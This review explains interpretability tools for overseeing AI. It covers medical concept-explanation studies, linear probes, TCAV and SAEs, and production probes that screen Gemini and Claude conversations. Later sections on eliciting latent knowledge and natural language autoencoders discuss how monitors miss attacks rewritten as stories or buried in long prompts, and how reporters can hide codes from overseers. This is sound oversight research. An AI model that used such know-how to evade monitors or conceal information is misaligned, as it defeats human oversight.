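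Overall, clinicians' trust in the model correlated very weakly with how much their reasons overlapped with the model's (0.09, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The correlation was 0.23 when clinician and model both diagnosed melanoma, and slightly negative when both diagnosed a harmless mole. For moles, the model's usual explanation was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma, and many clinicians disagreed with it.

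However, the clinicians trusted the model almost equally whether it reported high or low confidence. They agreed with its wrong diagnoses 63 percent of the time without explanations and 67.9 percent with them. This increase was not significant, and the plausible change ranges from a 1-point drop to an 11-point rise. The study therefore provides no evidence that the explanations made errors easier to catch, and it can't rule out that they made errors harder to catch.

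Bogani and colleagues found no overall effect of concepts on trust. However, participants who had edited concepts gave a lower rating than the answer-only group on one of eight measures, being less inclined to think that the model could beat a human novice. They had looked closely at the concepts and had often corrected them, so they had good reason to be less impressed. For an overseer, lower trust in a model that is wrong a fifth of the time can be an improvement.

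### A small gain among dermatologists

A second study by the same group did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each. They were right 79.9 percent of the time with only the model's diagnosis and 82.7 percent of the time with explanations as well (p = .013), or about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

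The improved design may explain why this study found a gain and the earlier one didn't. The model was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation it was most confident about instead of every feature it detected. The dermatologists also only had to diagnose, while the clinicians in the earlier study had to rate their trust and confidence each time as well.

But everyone saw the images first with the plain diagnosis and then again with explanations, and a second look might improve a diagnosis even without new information. Chanda and colleagues reply that, according to studies in radiology, doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. They could have tested this directly by showing some dermatologists the images with the plain diagnosis both times. The gain also wasn't significant among the 25 dermatologists who took part under more controlled conditions, with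 a device tracking their eyes. They improved by a similar amount, from 84.0 to 86.3 percent, so the group may just have been too small for the gain to reach significance.

The eye tracking suggests that using the explanations took extra effort. Dermatologists paused on more points of the screen when they had explanations, and most of all when they disagreed with the model. In those cases they averaged 22.7 pauses with explanations and 19.6 without. They evidently looked at the extra material, and perhaps some of the benefit came from spending more effort on the case.

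### Heatmaps and other explanations without concepts

Saliency maps, or heatmaps, show which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. A dermatologist who sees a highlighted patch still has to guess whether the model responded to the lesion's colour, its edge or a pen mark. Explanations that use concepts might identify which of these it was.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most used heatmaps or similar methods, and only six used concepts. About two-thirds of the studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60 percent as having a high risk of bias.

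Their most direct evidence for concepts comes from radiologists reading prostate MRI scans. In one study, ten radiologists rated heatmaps and related methods poorly for trust, clarity and usefulness, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. A companion study, also with ten radiologists, found that such explanations did not help them detect lesions. In a third study, seven radiologists used interactive concept-based explanations and reported better understanding and more trust. They also scored lesions more accurately on a standard scale of how suspicious a lesion looks.

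Ud Din and colleagues say this contrast supports the idea that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. The evidence is weak, because no radiologist compared the two types under the same conditions. The studies differed in design, and the explanations differed in more than their use of concepts, since one kind was interactive and the other highlighted the wrong places. A heatmap that highlighted the right places might have done much better.

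Some larger studies suggest that heatmaps add little. Among 35 neurosurgeons diagnosing brain scans, the AI's answer raised accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain. When the map led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31 percent of the time. In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw AI predictions with heatmaps during their normal work and didn't change their diagnoses.

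Explanations can help without naming concepts, for example by showing similar past cases or how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistent benefits for explanations of this kind. In one study, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. A doctor who compares a patient's scan with similar ones uses her own concepts, even though the explanation doesn't name any.

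Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong answers. Two found an improvement, both with designs meant to make clinicians weigh alternatives. Two found that explanations made clinicians worse at rejecting wrong answers, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. In the study with mixed results, six clinicians saw the model's scores for familiar attributes along with typical examples, which made them more confident in its answers whether those were right or wrong. By contrast, 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust reported an increase. Researchers who ask only about trust could therefore judge a tool favorably even though it makes errors more convincing.

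### How many concepts people can use

An explanation can use familiar concepts and still include too many. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online. Participants saw a photograph of a place and ticked which concepts it contained, such as "bed" or "lamp". Each tick updated the scores of four possible scenes, and participants then guessed which scene the model had chosen. Three groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, while a fourth saw only ten example photographs for each scene.

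People took longer and missed a larger share of the concepts when explanations used more of them. With 8 concepts, they spent 17 seconds on a typical photograph and spotted 72 percent of the concepts it contained. With 32, they spent 46 seconds and spotted 57 percent. But they guessed the model's answer about equally well in both cases (65 percent with 8 concepts and 64 percent with 32). The group with example photographs was right 60 percent of the time and took 12 seconds.

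The often-cited limit of 32 concepts comes from a separate question about preferences. Ramaswamy and colleagues offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts and told participants that longer ones matched the model more often. Eighty-two percent chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6 percent chose 64. These choices show how many concepts lay people are willing to read. Nobody did the task with more than 32 concepts, so the study doesn't show whether performance drops beyond that number. Professionals who already know the concepts might tolerate longer lists, or they might want shorter ones because they have less time.

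Even as a rough guide, the limit is a problem for many CBMs. The usual model for bird photographs has 112 concepts, and many designs that make CBMs more accurate add more. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts to keep the task manageable, and Furby and colleagues put theirs in a scrolling list so that people would not see them all at once. A designer can also show only the few concepts that matter most for a given case, but the overseer then depends on the program to choose them well and may never see a concept the model got wrong.

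### Explanations in fluent prose

Language models can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, which use familiar concepts without needing a fixed list of them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone, and three got advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Of those three, one got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one got a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and one got a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

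Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than radiologists who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis (p = .040). The list of five did not help significantly. All the advice used medical language, so the familiarity of the concepts can't explain these differences.

Some of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning when they adjusted statistically for this difference. They found no significant advantage when they kept only cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, but they point out that this restriction excludes many of the cases where advice makes the most difference.

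They think the reasoning helped radiologists tell good advice from bad, which fits the comparison with the list of five. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the list still gave that diagnosis 63 to 80 percent of the time, depending on whether the justification was correct. Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice 30 percent of the time. But those with the plain diagnosis followed it only 25 to 31 percent of the time, so the reasoning made radiologists no better at rejecting errors than almost no explanation did. It seems to have helped more by persuading them to accept correct advice.

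*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more favourable result for prose explanations, from an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. People scored 48.5 percent when they saw only the AI's answer, 47.0 percent when they also saw the probability that the answer was right, 55.5 percent when they saw the answer with explanations by human experts, and 72.5 percent when they saw it with explanations by a language model.

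Those explanations also helped people catch errors. When the AI was wrong, people with the language model's explanations found the right answer 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for those who saw only its answer. A bare probability raised this to 35.0 percent, about as much as the experts' explanations did. But it also led people to reject more of the AI's right answers, so their overall score didn't improve.

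Under the formula for S, the reported scores are consistent only if the AI answered 60 percent of the questions correctly. Someone who accepted every answer would therefore have scored 60 percent, but people who saw the answers without explanations scored only 48.5 percent. The explanations may have helped so much because readers can check each step of an LSAT explanation against the question. Even so, people who saw the explanations missed more than half of the AI's errors.

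Other experiments have found that prose explanations make people follow an AI more often without making them more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations of varying persuasiveness did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. People relied more on the AI's predictions, and their reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Fewer of those who read persuasive explanations beat the AI's accuracy.

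The conclusion an explanation argues for may matter as much as how well it reads. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which studies fact-checking, distinguishes explanations of why a claim is true or false from explanations of why the model is unsure. Both can use the same familiar words, but the second kind points readers to where the model is most likely to be wrong.

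### Familiar against unfamiliar concepts

None of these experiments compares familiar concepts with unfamiliar ones while keeping everything else the same. Bogani and colleagues, Furby and colleagues and both dermatology studies compare familiar concepts with no explanation at all, so any benefit could come from the extra information about the model rather than the familiar concepts. The radiology trial compares different ways of presenting medical language. The experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues comes closer because it compares concepts with an explanation that names none, and the concepts had an advantage of only about 4 or 5 points.

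Another test is to give everyone the same concepts and see whether the people who know them best benefit most. In the 2024 dermatology study, clinicians with more experience of examining skin under magnification gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely did such examinations were most accurate with the plain diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. Chanda and colleagues conclude that explanations favour people who already know the descriptive system. This supports the view that explanations should use the overseer's own concepts, and suggests that a specialist's concepts can hinder a less specialised colleague.

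By contrast, the 2025 study by Chanda and colleagues found no link between experience and benefit, but it measured experience by years as a dermatologist rather than by how often people used the technique. A dermatologist can practise for twenty years and seldom use these terms. Neither measure directly tests whether someone knows what the terms mean.

The sparrow experiment would be easy to adapt for a direct test. One group could see the six concepts under their usual names, and another could see the same six boxes labelled "feature 1" to "feature 6". Both groups could switch the boxes on and off and would have the same information about how the model reached its answer. Any difference in how often they caught the model's errors would come from the names. A third group could first study photographs with and without each numbered feature, to test whether a short lesson makes up for the missing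 names.

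## Whether a probe for a named concept reads that concept

Researchers have to choose the concepts of a concept bottleneck model before they train it. A probe can read a named concept from the activations of an existing model. An overseer can use one to get a score for "striped chest" from an ordinary bird classifier, or for "asks for help with a cyberattack" from a chatbot. Probes are mainly useful for detection, because they take little enough compute to run on every input. But a probe doesn't always measure the concept it is named after.

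To build a linear probe for "striped chest", a researcher collects photographs and labels each one as showing a striped chest or not. She runs them through the model, records the activation h at one layer, and fits

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a direction, b is a constant and σ again turns the sum into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the photographs labelled as striped and low for the others. The model itself doesn't change. She then chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the probe reports stripes, and tests it on new photographs.

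Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For a photograph with h = (1, 0.4), the sum is 2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1, so p is about 0.75 and the probe classifies it as striped. For another photograph with h = (0.2, 0.9), the sum is −1 and p is about 0.27.

The overseer's concept enters this procedure only through the examples and their labels. The probe can use anything that separates the two groups of photographs, and the overseer can't tell from its output, a single number, what it used. If most of the striped birds in the examples sat on branches, w may point partly towards branches.

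### Testing with concept activation vectors

A probe can show that a concept is readable from the activations, but not what the model does with it. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) tests whether the model's answers are sensitive to it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, train a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped pictures from those of random pictures, and take the direction v that points from the random side to the striped side. For each photograph of a zebra, they compute

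S = ∇z(h) · v

where z(h) is the model's score for "zebra" given the activation h. S is the rate at which that score rises as the activation moves a tiny step along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If 80 out of 100 have a positive S, the score is 0.8, which means that stripes usually push the model towards "zebra" but not how strongly.

Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

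The TCAV paper tested the method on networks whose reliance on captions could be checked. The training photographs showed zebras, cabs or cucumbers and had a caption at the bottom, which was sometimes wrong. If a network relied on the captions, its accuracy would fall on photographs without them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. In a separate experiment, 50 people looked at saliency maps from two of these networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. These people didn't see TCAV scores, so the work supports the accuracy of the scores but can't show that the scores help an overseer.

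### A probe that learns the concept itself

A flexible enough probe with enough examples might learn to recognise a concept that the model doesn't represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on random labels, giving each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can only learn these random labels by memorising them word by word. They call a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones its selectivity.

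| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform about equally well on the real labels. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, but the large neural network can learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

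The random labels aren't a perfect control, because memorising words is easier if the model's activations identify them clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after testing a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74 percent on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, so that a complicated probe counts against the result.

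Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes responded only to how far the model had got in its written reasoning. It shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, because a probe that reads only position would do equally well on the shuffled labels. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels.

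How much this problem matters depends on the overseer's task. If she wants an alarm for requests about cyberattacks, it matters little whether the model or the probe detects them, as long as the alarm works on new requests. But if she wants to know whether a model has noticed that it is being tested, a probe that detects tests by itself could give a positive result when the model hasn't noticed.

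### Information that the model doesn't use

A bird classifier's activations may contain information about water that has no effect on its answers. A probe for "water" would be accurate, and an overseer could wrongly conclude that the model identifies ducks by the water around them. To find out, she can remove the direction from the activation and see whether the answers change. If w has length 1, the new activation is

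h′ = h − (w·h)w

which has no component along w. She can also add a multiple of w and see whether the model reports more ducks.

*Refit the Probe* (2026), subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", points to a limit of the removal test. A model may represent water along several directions, so removing one might not change its answers even though it relies on water. The overseer can check for this by training a new probe on the altered activations. If the new probe still detects water, she hasn't removed the concept.

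A change in the answers can also be misleading, because the direction may contain more than its name suggests. This doubt arose about the "this is a test" direction that Anthropic's researchers subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations.

Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, studied this problem with computer-generated shapes. In one set of images, only triangles could be red. A network learned to detect striped triangles, and TCAV gave "red" a high score for that class. Nicolson thinks the network probably didn't use colour, because it found all 2,374 images with striped triangles in the test set. On this account, "red" scored highly because its direction had come to resemble the one for "triangle". This is plausible, but a network that used red as extra evidence would have made no mistakes either, because every red shape in these images was a triangle.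 Testing the network on striped red squares would distinguish the two explanations.

TCAV scores can also depend on the layer. In another of Nicolson's tests, "cross" seemed to count towards the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, though linear classifiers could detect crosses in both layers with over 93 percent accuracy. An overseer who looked at only one layer wouldn't know that the result was unstable.

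### Correlates of the concept

A probe's score can track something that merely accompanies the concept, just as leakage lets a concept value in a concept bottleneck model carry information beyond the named concept. Kim and colleagues made a direction for "CEO" from photographs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, presumably because CEOs often wear suits.

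The examples without the concept matter as much as the examples with it. Nicolson made directions for concepts that dermatologists use to diagnose melanoma, including regular and irregular vascular structures. These two are opposites, so their directions should be dissimilar. But when the examples without the concept were images with no vascular structures at all, the direction for "regular" was more similar to the direction for "irregular" than to that of any other concept. Both directions may have partly tracked whether any vascular structures were visible.

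The TCAV scores nevertheless looked right, since the irregular and atypical features counted towards "malignant", as a dermatologist would expect. With random images as the contrast, the odd similarity disappeared, but the classifiers were right only 50 to 65 percent of the time. Nicolson concludes that neither set of directions gives meaningful scores for the medical concepts. An overseer who checked the scores against medical knowledge would have accepted them.

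Testing a probe on new data can reveal that it has learned a correlate of the concept, but only if the correlation doesn't hold in the new data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. A single SAE feature achieved an AUC of 0.82, where AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random example of the concept higher than a random example without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But the feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. A probe that had learned this difference would pass any test on the same dataset, but a student could defeat it by deleting the final full stop.

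Another feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The feature works for an overseer who wants to detect the English phrase, but it captures only part of the concept for one who wants to detect mentions of living rooms in any language.

### Probes compared with SAE features

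An overseer who has a concept in mind can train a probe on labelled examples or look for SAE features that match it. Kantamneni and colleagues tested these approaches on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose activity differed most between examples with and without the concept. They compared these probes with five standard methods that work directly on the activations, including the linear probe described above.

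"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the other methods. For each dataset, the study选 the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test AUC, although they did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets. They also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight datasets whose test data differed from the training data, they often did worse than ordinary linear probes.

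The choice of baseline made a big difference. An earlier study at Anthropic had found SAE probes slightly better, but it took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes won 19.6 percent of the time against methods that read only the last token, but only 8.7 percent of the time when the ordinary probes could also draw on the whole text.

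Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly found in 2025 that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than SAEs did. These results favour starting from the overseer's concept when she has labelled examples of it. However, the advantage seems to come from the labels rather than from being easier to understand, since some of the methods that beat SAE probes were also hard to interpret.

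The DeepMind team still found SAEs good for discovering things they didn't expect. Kantamneni and colleagues discovered the full stops by looking at SAE features. They also noticed that a feature for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that 25 percent of the labels were wrong. They point out that an ordinary probe could have revealed both problems, but they checked this after they knew what to look for, so it doesn't show that they would have found the problems with a probe.

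An SAE feature with a convincing name can also miss many examples of its concept. These misses can go unnoticed because the name is based on texts that activated the feature, not on similar texts that didn't. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts like the ones that activated each feature. Of 1,347 features that scored highly for interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People judged some of the new texts that failed to activate a feature and found 79 percent of them indistinguishable from the originals.

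About 6 percent of these apparently clear features would therefore make poor alarms. This share may not hold for SAE features in general, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that stopped responding when the text was shortened. SAEs with more features had lower average sensitivity, so making an SAE larger may not solve the problem.

Newer SAEs might do better, but it's hard to tell. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six common tests of SAE quality and found that two should not be used. On some settings, those two tests gave SAEs worse scores the longer the SAEs were trained. The most reliable test was a probing test based on the 113 datasets, but it was still poor at distinguishing SAEs of similar design. Researchers are still developing the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work on SAEs that average over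 a whole conversation turn.

### Alarms for rare concepts

A probe can read its concept well and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 conversations contain a request for help with a cyberattack. A probe detects 90 percent of these requests and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other conversations. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so under 1 percent of its alarms are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

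rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

where r is how common the concept is, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.009 percent.

This is why a high AUC or accuracy can be misleading. Researchers often test probes on data where about half the examples contain the concept, and on such data about 99 percent of the same probe's alarms would be correct.

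### Probes in deployed systems

In 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described systems that use probes to screen conversations with their models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. Having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost. A probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as the second model, because Gemini already computes the activations it reads.

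A plain linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens in a prompt missed 13.69 percent of short attacks and 99.13 percent of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a message of 200 tokens, the average is 2, which would raise an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the harmful request.

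Kramár and colleagues designed a probe that averages over ten tokens at a time and reports the highest average. It missed 8.58 percent of short attacks and 3.03 percent of attacks in long prompts, although its training included no long prompts. But it missed 42.46 percent of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, about twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when given the prompts directly.

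The false alarms suggest that the probe responds partly to the subject of security, which is correlated with attacks. It flagged 6.71 percent of harmless questions about security, such as how a famous data breach happened, compared with 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts. It still clearly distinguishes attacks from these questions, since it flagged over 90 percent of short attacks. If 100 in 1,000,000 conversations were attacks and the rest resembled the ordinary coding prompts, about 1.3 percent of the probe's alarms would be real.

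Both companies deal with false alarms by adding a second check. In Google DeepMind's design, the probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for detecting harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange, and a second classifier, itself a small language model, examines those that score above a threshold. The final score combines the two. For a month, Anthropic ran the system on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second classifier,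 and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. Many of those flags may still be false alarms, because the 0.05 percent counts every exchange the system would have refused, whether or not the refusal was warranted.

In the earlier example, a second check with the same error rates would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 45 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes the two checks' errors are unrelated. If both react to security questions, the second will remove fewer false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, and that combining them worked better. They measured this agreement on attempted attacks, so the finding is better evidence about missed attacks than about false alarms.

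### What the reviewer of an alarm needs

A reviewer can use scores to decide which alarms to look at first, but not to determine whether any of them is real. Reviewing the 10,089 alarms in the first example would take her about 336 hours at two minutes each. She could save time if she knew which part of the conversation had raised the score, particularly when the prompt is as long as several books. It would also help to know how often alarms with similar scores had been real, and what kinds of harmless conversation the probe tends to flag.

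She also needs to know what the labellers meant by the concept. Kramár and colleagues counted a request to explain a past data breach as harmless. A reviewer who considered any discussion of a breach suspicious would confirm alarms that the probe's makers would call false.

The name gives her something to look for. If the alarm is for "asks for help with a cyberattack", she can read the conversation and decide whether it does. The same is true when the reviewer is an AI. Gemini 2.5 Flash does its part of the screening from a written prompt, and Anthropic trained its second classifier on examples generated from written rules about what counts as harmful. It would be hard to write such a prompt or rules for feature 4,112 without first working out what the feature represents. But both companies measured how accurate their classifiers are, not how well people review the alarms, so they give no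 figure for how much the name helps a human reviewer.

Reading the conversation is less useful for checking a probe when the concept concerns the model's own state. If a probe indicates that a model represents a conversation as a test, a reviewer may agree that the conversation looks like one, but that doesn't show that the model represents it that way. The reviewer would need to know whether the probe also activates on real conversations that merely look like tests, and whether removing the probe's direction from the model's activations changes its behavior.

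## Whether a translation into plain language can be trusted

A probe gives an overseer a score for one concept that she chose in advance. A tool that turned activations into sentences could reveal things she hadn't thought to look for, in words she already knows. This would mainly help her detect and diagnose faults. But she can't read the activations herself, so she has no simple way to check whether the translation is right.

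### The vault and the diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe this problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, receives video from the vault's camera and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera would show if the AI took them. The AI then chooses actions whose predicted videos look good to people. Sometimes the diamond is safe, but sometimes a thief has tampered with the camera and the video looks just as good. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show.

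The vault's owner therefore adds a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" She trains it on cases simple enough that people are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would answer all of these cases correctly. A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's representation of the room and states its location in human terms. A human simulator uses the activations only to determine what the video will show, and then predicts what a person who watched it would say.

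| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the thief fails | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: the thief takes the diamond in plain view | "No" | "No" |
| Later: the thief takes it after faking the video | "No" | "Yes" |

Neither reporter makes errors in training, so the training data can't determine which one the owner gets. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces those mistakes.

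Harder training data might separate the two. The person who plans the tampering could also label the result, since she knows things that a viewer would miss. Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could then simulate a more careful person, who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people that physics, but this might take far more computation than training the predictor did. People could also adopt the predictor's model of the world, much as supporters of the second view recommend. But the model that best predicts the video may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", in which case people would still need a translation.

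Another reply is to penalise something other than wrong answers. A penalty on complexity might rule out a human simulator, because it has to contain a model of human reasoning. But the translator becomes more complex as the predictor grows, while human reasoning stays the same, so for a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues think penalising computation is more promising, because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. They also consider comparing answers across similar cases. A reporter that mentions a theft only when people could see it would look suspicious, though it might learn to give consistent false answers.

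These arguments show only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that work however capable AI becomes. Christiano still gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that such a method exists.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes a popular one, in which a second model reconstructs the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter earns a reward when the reconstruction is good. A translator should do well because its answers carry information about the activations. But a reporter could also earn the reward by hiding a code in its phrasing. If someone removed that code, the reporter could hide another in its answers to questions nobody can check,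 such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a similar design, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Write h for the activation, AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor. Training minimises the average of

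‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. To make results comparable, they report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (error of the NLA) / (error of always guessing the average activation).

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

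The two copies can't do this at first. The verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages cut off at random points and asked it to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut-off. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this training, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

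The verbalizer then trains by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that let the reconstructor get closer to the original activation. The reconstructor meanwhile keeps learning from the new descriptions. In the study, which covered three Claude models, this stage raised the NLAs' FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss compares only activations, so gibberish would score as well as English if the reconstructor could decode it. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their FVE rose. The summaries give the verbalizer a readable style to start from, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discourages it from drifting too far from that style. A length limit also prevents it from copying out a long text, but neither the loss nor any of these measures requires the descriptions to be true.

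The reinforcement learning stage uses no human answers, so it doesn't directly reward a verbalizer for writing what a person would believe. The first stage comes closer, because it teaches the verbalizer to write what Claude guessed from the text. A verbalizer that learned only this would resemble a human simulator, with Claude in place of the human.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* that verbalizers learn to report more than the text contains. They used copies of four open models that had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They gave verbalizers activations from passages that were identical for all three words and contained none of them. The verbalizers named the model's own secret word at 12 to 25 percent of positions, and another copy's word at no more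 than 2.8 percent. Since the text couldn't have revealed the right word, the verbalizers must have got it from the activations. This is good evidence that an NLA can reveal something a model conceals, though a common noun is probably easier to put into words than a plan.

### Hidden codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. If the descriptions carried hidden information in their wording or the order of their points, rewriting would destroy it. But the fraction of variance explained (FVE) dropped only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but that also removes ordinary information.

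These checks can't detect a code that consists of false statements. Suppose a verbalizer writes "lantern" whenever a story contains a key, and the reconstructor learns to read "lantern" as "key". The French translation will contain "lanterne", and the code will still work. The Alignment Research Center's second objection was about codes of this kind.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small NLAs trained on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on some false statements. Dingeto then replaced it with a second reconstructor that had not been trained on the verbalizer's descriptions. The share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true statements still affected it. The experiment shows that codes can arise without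 anyone intending them, but not whether the much larger NLAs for Claude contain any.

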